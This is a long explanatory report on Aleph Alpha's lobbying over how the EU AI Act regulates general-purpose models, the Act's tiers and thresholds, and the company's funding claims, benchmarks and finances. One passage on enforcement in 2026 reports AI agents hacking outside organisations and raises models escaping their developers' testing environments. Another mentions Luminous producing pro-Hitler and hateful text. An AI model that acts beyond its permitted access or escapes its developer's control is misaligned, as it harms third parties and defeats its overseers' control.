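# Aleph Alpha's record and its influence on European AI policy

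## The company and the dispute over regulating AI models

Aleph Alpha is a German company that develops large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded it in Heidelberg in 2019. It sells to businesses and public authorities and has no consumer product. It first became known for Luminous, a family of models built on its own research and code. It told customers that they could trace an answer to its sources. The city of Heidelberg became a customer, using the company's technology for Lumi, an assistant that answers residents' questions.

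By 2023 German politicians and industry treated Aleph Alpha as a national champion, a company that a government promotes as its country's contender in an industry. The best-known models were American, and few German firms trained large models of their own. Advocates of technological sovereignty, roughly the ability to use and control key technology without depending on foreign suppliers, could cite Aleph Alpha as a domestic supplier. Bosch, SAP and the retail conglomerate Schwarz Group joined a financing round in November 2023, which the company put at more than $500 million, a figure that reporters later challenged. Aleph Alpha argued in Brussels that year that the EU's AI Act should regulate uses of AI and not the underlying models, and the German government took the same position. In September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with the Canadian company Cohere.

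### Duties on the developer or on the use

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves the rest alone. When preparing its proposal, the European Commission expected this last group to make up about 85% of all systems, according to a Commission Q&A.

That scheme suits a product with one purpose, but a language model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The Act's term for such a model is "general-purpose AI model". In the 2023 negotiations, most people said "foundation model" and meant roughly the same thing. Under the Act, a model becomes a "system" only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

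Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds it into a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the toolmaker has to manage risks, check its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the system. Legislators could have adopted only these rules for high-risk uses, which would have placed no obligations on the company that trained the model.

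The case for putting duties on model developers is that a toolmaker may be unable to meet its own duties. If its tool ranks women lower because of patterns in the text the model learned from, the toolmaker will see the skewed rankings but not the training data behind them. The developer has that data, and any correction it makes to the model reaches every product built on that model.

The argument against regulating models starts from the same example. The developer may not know that anyone is ranking job applicants with its model. Another customer may use the model to write product descriptions, where a mistake does little harm, yet a duty to examine it for every risk would treat both uses alike. Opponents also argue that compliance is expensive and that small European developers lack the staff for it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had moved to the AI start-up Mistral, warned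 that the Act could kill the company, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the highest level.

A modest compromise between the two positions would require the developer to give the toolmaker enough information to do its job, and little else. Much of the bargaining in late 2023 concerned how far beyond that the law should go.

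### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated systems according to their intended purpose and had no chapter on foundation models. The omission became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position, which placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models. Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission then negotiated the text of the law in closed meetings known as the trilogue.

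By the 24 October meeting, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on a tiered approach, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2023). All foundation models would be subject to some obligations, and the most influential ones would be subject to more. The proposed criteria for identifying the most influential models included the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), computing resources and benchmark scores. ITPro described the tiers as already agreed, which probably overstates how settled they were.

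The planned approach to foundation models lasted less than three weeks. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked for it to be withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting early. The two governments argued that it would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, told the association that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". A few days later he put them at even.

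The two governments and Italy then set out an alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper dated 18 November. Non-papers are informal position documents that governments circulate during EU negotiations. The three governments rejected both the tiers and "un-tested norms" for foundation models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Press accounts at the time called the codes voluntary, but every developer would have had to publish a model card, a short document on how a model works, what it can do and where it fails. An AI governance body could check the cards, and there would be no penalties at first.

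Harry Borovick, general counsel of the legal-software company Luminance, told ITPro that the plan had "little teeth". Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) quotes an unnamed Parliament official who called the plan "a declaration of war".

On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that borrowed from both camps. According to DLA Piper's summary, it replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", kept binding documentation for all such models in the form of model cards, and provided for codes of practice. Parliament's negotiators replied on 24 November that they could accept codes of practice as a supplement to legal transparency duties for all foundation models, provided that smaller companies, civil society and academics drafted them.

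The last scheduled trilogue began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours. IAPP (2023), citing a document seen by Reuters, reported that negotiators had reached provisional terms on models by the morning of 7 December. Under those terms, the Commission would keep a list of models that pose a "systemic risk", and providers would publish detailed summaries of their training content. Disagreement over police use of AI delayed agreement on the rest. The three institutions reached a political agreement late on 8 December. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

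### What the three texts required

Parliament added Article 28b, which set duties for all foundation models, including those under open-source licences. In the final Act, the rules for models are in Articles 51 to 56 and the fines are in Article 101.

| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | Extensive technical documentation and usable instructions for companies building on the model; registration in an EU database | A model card for every foundation model, covering for example its size, intended use, limits and studies of bias | All providers: technical documentation for the authorities on request, and information for companies building on the model. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk |
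| **Copyright** | Developers of generative models publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data | No provision | All providers: a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a public summary of training content |
| **Risk assessment** | All developers identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | No separate legal duty; codes of conduct to address security against abuse | Systemic-risk models only: assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack |
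| **Testing** | All developers test and evaluate the model throughout its life cycle, with independent experts involved | No required standard; security testing by simulated attack appears as an example of model-card content | Systemic-risk models: state-of-the-art evaluation, including documented adversarial testing. Other providers record the tests they ran, unless the open-source exemption applies |
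| **Sanctions** | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None at first; possible later, after repeated uncorrected breaches and an impact assessment | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Parliament wanted to require everyone who develops a foundation model to assess its risks and test it. The final Act imposes those duties only on the upper tier, which the three governments had opposed altogether. The documentation that all providers must produce resembles the model card, but it is required by law and enforced with fines. The final text differs most from the non-paper on copyright, which the non-paper does not mention.

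The AI Act also kept the term "codes" but gave codes a different role. Under the non-paper, a code would have replaced legal duties, except for the model card. Under *Article 53* of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its legal duties. A provider that does not follow a code must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

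The Act assigns models to tiers by their capabilities and uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, it is presumed to have them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25.

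The Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if it falls below the compute threshold, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the model rules. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose, and so falls in the lower tier, if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the upper threshold.

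Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or refuses access to a model for evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or three per cent of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so for a start-up with turnover below €500 million it is €15 million.

### The rules in December 2026

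The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them, and its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the companies. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code drafted by independent experts.

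Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, as Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its developer's testing environment, which the negotiators hardly discussed in 2023. Models on the market before August 2025 have until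 2 August 2027 to comply.

Legislators have made one substantive amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe pointed out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. It changed the rules on codes of practice only slightly. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act, but providers may still rely on one that has been judged adequate. The consolidated text of 27 July kept the 10^25 threshold, although the Commission had said earlier in the year that it was reviewing the figure.

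The amendment changed the rules on uses far more. It delayed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In the recruitment example, the company that trained the model can already be fined under the AI Act, while the company that sells the ranking tool has another year before its high-risk duties begin.

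## Did Aleph Alpha change the rules on general-purpose AI?

Aleph Alpha argued against putting duties on every company that trains a general-purpose AI model, but the final Act does so. Two lobbying watchdogs, LobbyControl in Cologne and Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels, still count the company among the winners of the negotiations. They compare the Act with Parliament's position of June 2023, under which all developers of foundation models would have had to assess and reduce risks. They attribute much of the difference to Aleph Alpha, Mistral and the two governments that listened to them.

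### The watchdogs' case

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries (the most senior officials below a minister) between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). These included meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economics minister Robert Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, a country house north of Berlin, where he met the entire government.

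LobbyControl also obtained the company's lobbying papers, in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. Germany took up the same demand. In October, after French, German and Italian officials had met industry representatives, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The three governments circulated their non-paper the following month.

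Felix Duffy of LobbyControl concluded in a joint statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) that privileged access for Aleph Alpha "led to a watering down of the rules". *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, LobbyControl's report on lobbying in Brussels (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024), treats the episode as an example of companies using member states as a mouthpiece. Andrulis seemed pleased. "The current version of the AI Act is fine," he said, crediting "a lot of work" with significant improvements near the end.

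All this is good evidence that the company had access and that the government agreed with it, but the claim that its access caused the agreement rests mostly on the order of events. Other writers at the time made the same claim without documenting it. Jascha Bareis wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that Germany, France and Italy had acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Kohn and van Neerven, who work at a law firm, wrote the same in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023).

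### What the company spent

Aleph Alpha declared lobbying costs of between €30,001 and €40,000 for 2023, and lobbying staff equivalent to 0.35 full-time posts, or less than two working days a week. These figures come from the company's entry in the official register of those who lobby the Bundestag and the federal government (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). By comparison, Microsoft and Meta have yearly EU lobbying budgets of at least €7 million and €9 million, according to Katzemich and colleagues.

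Aleph Alpha could have influenced the government despite spending little on lobbying, because spending is a poor measure of access. A meeting with the chancellor costs a founder little, and a national champion does not need to pay an agency to arrange one. Companies have to declare their lobbying spending and staff, while German ministries disclose nothing about whom they meet, as Katzemich and colleagues point out. Aleph Alpha also belonged to two trade associations, Bitkom and the KI Bundesverband, whose work for their members does not appear as the company's own staff time.

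The staff figures look unreliable. In its first Lobbyregister entry, dated 17 August 2023 (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023), Aleph Alpha declared that 51 to 60 people worked on lobbying. It may have entered a wider headcount by mistake.

### Others who wanted the same thing

Mistral's access in Paris was at least as good. The company started in April 2023 and had 22 employees, yet within about two months its representatives had met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department. President Macron hosted Mistral and another start-up, Dust, for dinner at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the top of the French state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before.

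Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former digital minister. While in office in 2022, he had called for more regulation of AI. France's transparency authority later barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

*Byte by byte*, by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, cites someone with knowledge of the trilogue who said that Germany increasingly supported the French position. If that is right, France led and Germany followed, so Aleph Alpha's influence explains less of Germany's position. But this comes from one anonymous source, and a government can follow another more willingly when a company at home wants the same thing.

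The large American firms had been making the argument for longer. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had said much the same to EU officials just before it released ChatGPT. Wissing's formula, that Europe should regulate the applications and not the technology, is almost word for word what Microsoft said. This weakens the watchdogs' best evidence, the match between Aleph Alpha's papers and Germany's position, because much of the industry was asking for the same thing by the summer of 2023.

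American companies also had far more people to argue for this. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, recalled Microsoft staff urging her in March to support voluntary commitments. By the time of the watchdog's count in autumn 2023, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, the American firms lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, and Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had served as a front.

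Other European companies and industry groups objected too. In 2023 the Airbus chairman René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg started an open letter, signed by 150 companies, that warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" for anyone developing or using foundation models. In November BDI and MEDEF, the main German and French industry federations, wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules for models, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. On the other side, KIRA, a German centre on AI risks, states in the Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2024) that it campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose AI, and a group of AI experts wrote to the German government in late November to warn against dropping foundation models.

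### Berlin before and after the meetings

Andrulis had made his objections public before the first of the 12 meetings, in written evidence for a Bundestag committee hearing on 24 May (*Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*). He went through Parliament's draft Article 28b and asked how a small company was supposed to comply. To show that it had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, the environment, fundamental rights and democracy, he argued, a developer would need to hire or buy in experts in every one of these fields. He said rich foreign companies with large legal teams could manage that, which was why they were calling for strong regulation. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million by then.

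What the government thought at that point is less clear. An internal economics ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because of the heavy media coverage. The ministry was therefore already looking for a role in AI, and a German model developer would have suited it well. The memo does not show that the ministry had a view on regulating models.

But the Council's earlier texts had moved toward stricter rules for general-purpose AI. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed leaving it outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. The French presidency then added duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in high-risk systems, and the Czech presidency went further, proposing that such AI meet all the high-risk requirements. Given this history, Kohn and van Neerven call the resistance of November 2023 a "sudden U-turn".

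That is probably too strong for Germany. A Council text is a common position, and a government may accept one it argued against. The duties in the 2022 texts also depended on a possible high-risk use, so a government that preferred to regulate applications could accept them more easily than Article 28b, which applied to foundation models however people used them. Still, Germany's open resistance came after the meetings had begun, so the watchdogs have the stronger case on timing. But Parliament adopted Article 28b in the same month the meetings started, which makes it hard to tell whether Germany was responding to the new lobbying or to the new article.

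Whether Germany would have objected without Aleph Alpha matters because much depended on Germany's vote. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four states that together have 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the population between them, but France and Italy alone have less than 30%. If Germany had stayed with the Spanish presidency's plan, France would have needed several other allies to block it.

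There is a decent argument that Aleph Alpha made the difference. Most German firms will buy AI models or build on them, and few will train one. Bareis pointed out that the non-paper would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few developers to the thousands of companies and public bodies that use their models. On that view, Germany was acting against the interests of much of its economy, and favouritism towards one developer would help explain why. But BDI, which represents German industry as a whole, also opposed the two-tier rules. Either it saw its members' interests differently or it wanted less regulation in general.

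Events after the deal suggest that the German government had its own reasons. Aleph Alpha welcomed the political agreement on 12 December 2023, but six weeks later it was still unclear whether the government would approve the text. On 26 January, the KI Bundesverband (2024), the AI industry association to which Aleph Alpha belonged, said it was surprised and asked whether a failure of the Act might do more damage than its flaws. A government acting mainly for Aleph Alpha would have had little reason to hesitate by then. Most likely, officials already leaned against rules for models, and the company gave them a respectable reason to say so, which made them firmer.

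### How much of what it asked for survived

Aleph Alpha's position varied. On 24 October 2023, the day of the fourth trilogue, it signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with two smaller AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories accepted that every developer of a foundation model should document it and test it internally for weaknesses. For "closed" models, which developers do not publish with documentation, they proposed risk assessments, testing by outside experts and regular independent audits.

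This is very different from regulating only applications. The signatories called it "a possible middle ground", so it may have been a fallback position for Brussels while the company pressed for more in Berlin. Or perhaps the motive was commercial, since a company that marketed itself as transparent could expect the heavier burden to fall on OpenAI.

| What Aleph Alpha asked for | Outcome in the final Act |
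|---|---|
| Rules for applications only (lobbying papers) | No. All providers of general-purpose models have duties |
| Relief for small developers from broad risk assessment and lifelong testing with independent experts (May 2023) | Yes, for models without systemic risk |
| Copyright left to other laws (May 2023) | No. All providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
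| No tier based on training compute (October 2023) | No. The Act has a threshold of 10^25 operations |
| No further duties for open models once developers have documented and tested them (October 2023) | Mostly. Open-source models without systemic risk escape even the documentation duties, but the copyright duties remain |
| Outside testing and audits for all closed models (October 2023) | No. The law demands adversarial testing only for systemic-risk models, and no regular outside audit |

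Aleph Alpha lost on its main principle and on copyright, but it gained relief from risk assessment and testing. The Act's requirements for closed models are lighter than those in the statement the company had signed.

The relief was largely in place before Germany and France intervened. Kohn and van Neerven report that after the October trilogue Parliament had already given up on uniform rules for all foundation models, and that the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading, mostly non-European providers. Under the Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November, all developers would have had to supply technical documentation and proof that they complied with copyright law. Only those with the most powerful models would also have had to assess systemic risks, register in an EU database and submit to audits. The final Act has much the same structure, without the registration and the audits. If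 the Franco-German revolt removed those two duties, Aleph Alpha's own models would probably never have triggered them anyway. The revolt may have prevented stricter rules from returning in the last weeks, but no draft from that period shows it.

### Who gained from the compute threshold

The threshold can be checked against one of the company's own models. Aleph Alpha gives the size of its two Pharia-1 language models as seven billion parameters each. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, a model of that size would reach 10^25 operations only after

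10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 238 trillion. Suppose instead that the company trained it on 10 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. The compute is then 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 operations, about one twenty-fourth of the threshold. That is still over the Commission's 10^23 mark for general-purpose models, so the company would have the basic duties on documentation and copyright and none of those for systemic risk.

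Aleph Alpha therefore clearly benefited from a rule it had opposed. The October signatories had argued that the number of operations bears no relation to the risk a model poses, and that any fixed figure would need constant updating and would be easy to get round. Aleph Alpha may also have had a more practical worry, that the threshold would apply to the kind of model it still hoped to build. In May Andrulis had told the Bundestag that Europe needed a sovereign alternative to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and in March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory named GPT-4 as the only system in the world above the threshold.

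The same threshold spared every other developer of smaller models, including American ones, and the Spanish presidency had proposed a tier based on compute before the October trilogue. The fact that Aleph Alpha benefited is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the rules.

### From opposition to compliance

The company's public comments on the Act were lukewarm. In its statement of 12 December 2023, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the deal. It thought late changes would prevent overregulation "in certain areas", but warned that rules stricter than those elsewhere would put Europe at a disadvantage. Andrulis later called the law "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", but expected the costs of compliance to hurt, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. When Germany's incoming coalition talked of revising the Act in 2025, he told the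 start-up news site Sifted that there were "plenty of small things" to improve. Andrulis had clearly wanted changes to the drafts and was relieved to get some, but none of these remarks shows who brought them about.

By then the company was preparing to comply. In June 2024 Sohn (2024), a member of its legal staff, gave a talk on the duty to inform companies that build on a model, and listed a model card, product documentation and contract terms as ways to meet it. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the company told the AI Office it intended to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the Code of Practice. It left out the chapter on systemic risk, whose duties apply only to companies with systemic-risk models. This was in line with its move away from the most advanced models and towards services for businesses,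 which included adapting models made by others. Signing the copyright chapter was more of a concession, because Andrulis had told the Bundestag two years earlier that copyright did not belong in an AI law.

Aleph Alpha has continued to lobby, on a slightly larger scale. For 2025 it declared €50,001 to €60,000 in lobbying spending and half a full-time post. *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its Lobbyregister entry of 31 July 2026, lists four aims. The company wants a workable German law to implement the AI Act, a "technology-open" reading of copyright law, and for the AI Act to be applied uniformly across Europe, with little bureaucracy and with regard for providers based in Germany. The fourth aim concerns the EU's data protection regulation, but its description repeats the AI Act text word for word, apparently a copying error. The company does not ask legislators anywhere in the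 entry to lift the duties on models.

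## What Aleph Alpha promised and what it delivered

German ministers listened to Aleph Alpha in 2023 partly because it looked like a serious rival to the American AI companies. Its most impressive claim was that it had raised more than $500 million from seven new investors and several existing ones (Aleph Alpha, 2023). It announced this on 6 November, four days before France and Germany asked negotiators to drop the planned rules on foundation models.

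### The financing round

In June 2024 the blogger Thomas Knüwer called Aleph Alpha's funding round a fairy tale, and in July the business magazine Capital and the start-up news site Gründerszene reported what the total consisted of. Companies normally raise money by selling new shares, but only about €110 million of the total was paid for shares. Another €300 million was research funding for a subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research, and €60 million was order commitments.

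A company can spend equity more or less as it likes, but it has to spend research funding on research. An order commitment is a future sale, and the company still has to pay for the work of fulfilling it. The parts add up to €470 million, or about $503 million at the exchange rate of the time, so the headline total was accurate, but less than a quarter of it was investment in the ordinary sense.

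Aleph Alpha responded to the criticism by giving Gründerszene details of the round. Its original press release had already mentioned "a substantial investment in applied research by Ipai", an AI business park in Heilbronn, along with joint business commitments and licences that investors had bought in advance. But the release gave no amounts for these, so readers could not tell that they made up most of the total.

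The company's accounts support the lower figure. In Germany, whatever investors pay for new shares above their nominal value goes into a capital reserve. Aleph Alpha's group financial statements, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, list that reserve at €138.5 million at the end of 2024. The company had raised about €28 million before the 2023 round, so another €110 million would bring the total to about €138 million.

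The research funding is harder to trace. The group's operating income for 2024 and 2025 totaled €82.7 million. Even if all of that came from Ipai, more than two thirds of the €300 million must have been paid in another year, paid to someone outside the group, or not yet paid.

### Luminous and its rivals

Aleph Alpha had made its main technical claim nine months earlier, in the press release *Luminous* (2023). It wrote that Luminous was the first European language model "on par with the world's leading AI language models". Andrulis said his team was playing in the Champions League.

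Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks* gives the scores behind the claim. The company used public software to run its models on 16 standard tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge. For most questions, the software checks which of several given answers the model rates as most probable.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Average score on 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
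| GPT-3 (davinci) | OpenAI | 175 billion | 53.7 |
| Luminous-supreme | Aleph Alpha | 70 billion | 53.4 |
| OPT | Meta | 175 billion | 52.2 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | 49.3 |

On a longer list of 28 tests, Luminous-supreme scored 49.3, slightly ahead of GPT-3's 48.7. GPT-3 was two and a half times as large, so Luminous-supreme was cheaper to run. Matching GPT-3 was an achievement for a company of Aleph Alpha's size.

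But GPT-3 dated from 2020. The comparison left out ChatGPT, which had been available for eleven weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than a month later. Some of the scores were no better than guesswork. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing would get about half the answers right. Luminous-supreme got 43.3% and GPT-3 got 47.6%. An average that includes such results cannot show which of two models is better when they are less than a point apart.

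Aleph Alpha expected to pull ahead with Luminous-World, a 300-billion-parameter model it planned to release later in 2023. That December, Stanford researchers were still testing the three existing sizes. The company's next family of models had seven billion parameters, about a fortieth of the number planned for Luminous-World.

Stanford's *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) is the best outside evidence on Luminous. It tested 31 models on the same questions, including school mathematics, medical licensing exams, legal reasoning and translation, and ranked them by how often each beat the others. GPT-4 came first, and no Luminous model was among those the researchers singled out as strong overall or best on a particular test. They did single out Yi, a Chinese model with 34 billion parameters, so by then Luminous-supreme had lost its advantage in size as well.

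Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, tried to find Luminous for his catalogue of open models and failed. After Aleph Alpha marked its documentation as deprecated, he wondered whether Luminous had ever been a working language model or was another provider's model under a new name. The Stanford test shows that Luminous did work, since the team ran it with access that Aleph Alpha had given them. Dingemanse offered no evidence that it was another provider's model, and Aleph Alpha had published its architecture and the amount of text it was trained on. His complaint that outsiders could not inspect the model itself is fair.

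### Explaining the answers

Aleph Alpha sold Luminous on explainability as well as test scores. In April 2023 it added a feature that showed customers which passages of a source had led to an answer and which contradicted it. The feature used AtMan (short for "attention manipulation"), a method that came from work with the Technical University of Darmstadt. AtMan reduces the weight the model gives to one piece of the input at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes. If reducing a sentence's weight makes the probability drop sharply, the software highlights that sentence as important to the answer.

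This is useful to a clerk who has to check an answer against a long file. Aleph Alpha (2023) claimed much more for it, including the "successful prevention of hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), and declared generative AI ready for critical work in law, healthcare and banking. The company published no error rates with the announcement. AtMan can identify the sentence that a model relied on, but the model's answer can still misstate that sentence. The company could also withhold answers that had no matching source, which would prevent some fabrications but not misstatements of a real source.

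Aleph Alpha also said in the announcement that the AI Act would probably require traceability. The company was advertising a product that might help customers comply with the law a month before its chief, Andrulis, told the Bundestag how hard Parliament's draft would be on a small developer.

Aleph Alpha made similar claims for its new "control" models of mid-2023, which it had trained to follow instructions. Andrulis called them the only option on the market that offered "explainability, reproducibility and trust". Hahn reported in *Control AI*, an article for the technology site heise, that no benchmark results were available and that the company would not name its pilot customers.

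Around the time of the financing round, several German newspapers reported that, in the company's public test environment, Luminous had produced arguments in favour of Hitler and hostile statements about Muslims and women. The fact-checking site Mimikama summarised the reports. Many models of the period would produce such text when their developers had not trained them to refuse. It was more embarrassing for Aleph Alpha because the company had promoted its AI as trustworthy and in line with European values.

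### Customers in 2023

In April 2023 Aleph Alpha described its products as "the only choice" for companies and authorities that wanted to stay independent, but by November it called them "the prime choice". Between those months, Hahn listed customers and partners that included the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub, a federal ministry, the state of Baden-Württemberg, the city of Heidelberg, and consulting firms such as adesso and Sopra Steria.

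Heidelberg's assistant, Lumi, was Aleph Alpha's showcase in the public sector. It went live in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and answered in simple language. According to the company, Lumi drew only on data supplied by the city and gave a source for every statement. This was a sensible design for a city administration, and many organisations later built chatbots the same way. The company's account includes no figures on how many residents used Lumi or how often its answers were right, so it shows that Aleph Alpha could deliver a public service, but not how well the service worked.

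None of these customers can have been paying much. Capital reported that in 2023 Aleph Alpha had revenue of less than €1 million, against an internal target of $6 million, and lost €18.9 million. With revenue that low, most of the projects were probably pilots.

### From models to business software

In late August 2024 Aleph Alpha launched PhariaAI, which it called an operating system for generative AI. Companies and authorities can use its tools to build AI applications, test them, keep records of what they do and run them on their own servers or in the cloud. It comes with templates for common jobs such as summarising documents and answering questions about them. Customers can choose the underlying language model, including models from other developers.

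Andrulis explained the change to Bloomberg in September, in an interview Dingemanse quotes: "Just having a European LLM is not sufficient as a business model." He said it did not justify the investment. By 2024 a customer could get a good open-weight model for free, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while training a better one cost more every year. But a ministry with a free model still needed someone to connect it to its files, control who could see what, and prove to auditors that the system worked as it should. Aleph Alpha could charge for that work no matter who had trained the model.

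The company released its two Pharia-1 models alongside PhariaAI and claimed that they matched the latest open models with seven to eight billion parameters. This was a far more modest claim than the one it had made 18 months earlier, when it compared Luminous with the world's best models. The licence described in Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control* allowed outsiders to use the models only for research and teaching. Dingemanse ranked Pharia in the middle of his openness index.

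Aleph Alpha's researchers kept looking for more efficient ways to adapt models to new languages and technical fields under the new strategy. Dingemanse therefore overstated the change when calling it a move away from the company making its own models. Most language models cut text into fixed fragments, which fit badly when the text differs from the training data. Heise reported on an Aleph Alpha design that instead reads single characters and assembles them into words. To test it at scale, the team replaced the part of Meta's Llama 3.1 that reads text and kept the core of the American model, according to Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*.

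### Revenue, losses and layoffs

Revenue rose steeply after 2023, and so, a year later, did the losses.

| € million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | below 1 | 31.0 | 41.5 |
| Other operating income | – | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Staff costs | – | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Bought-in services | – | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Net loss | 18.9 | 2.1 | 34.1 |
| Cash in the bank at year-end | – | 92.8 | 67.8 |

The first column may not be comparable with the others. Capital took its 2023 figures from the company's annual accounts, which probably cover the parent company alone, while the figures for 2024 and 2025 cover the whole group. The group's accumulated losses were €29.6 million at the end of 2023. A loss of €18.9 million that year is consistent with this total, but the total doesn't show whether the loss was the parent company's or the whole group's. If Aleph Alpha Research or another subsidiary had income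 of its own in 2023, revenue grew less than the table suggests.

The small loss in 2024 is also misleading, because without other operating income and interest on its bank deposits, the group would have lost €15.4 million that year and €36.4 million in 2025. Staff costs more than doubled between the two years, while revenue grew by a third.

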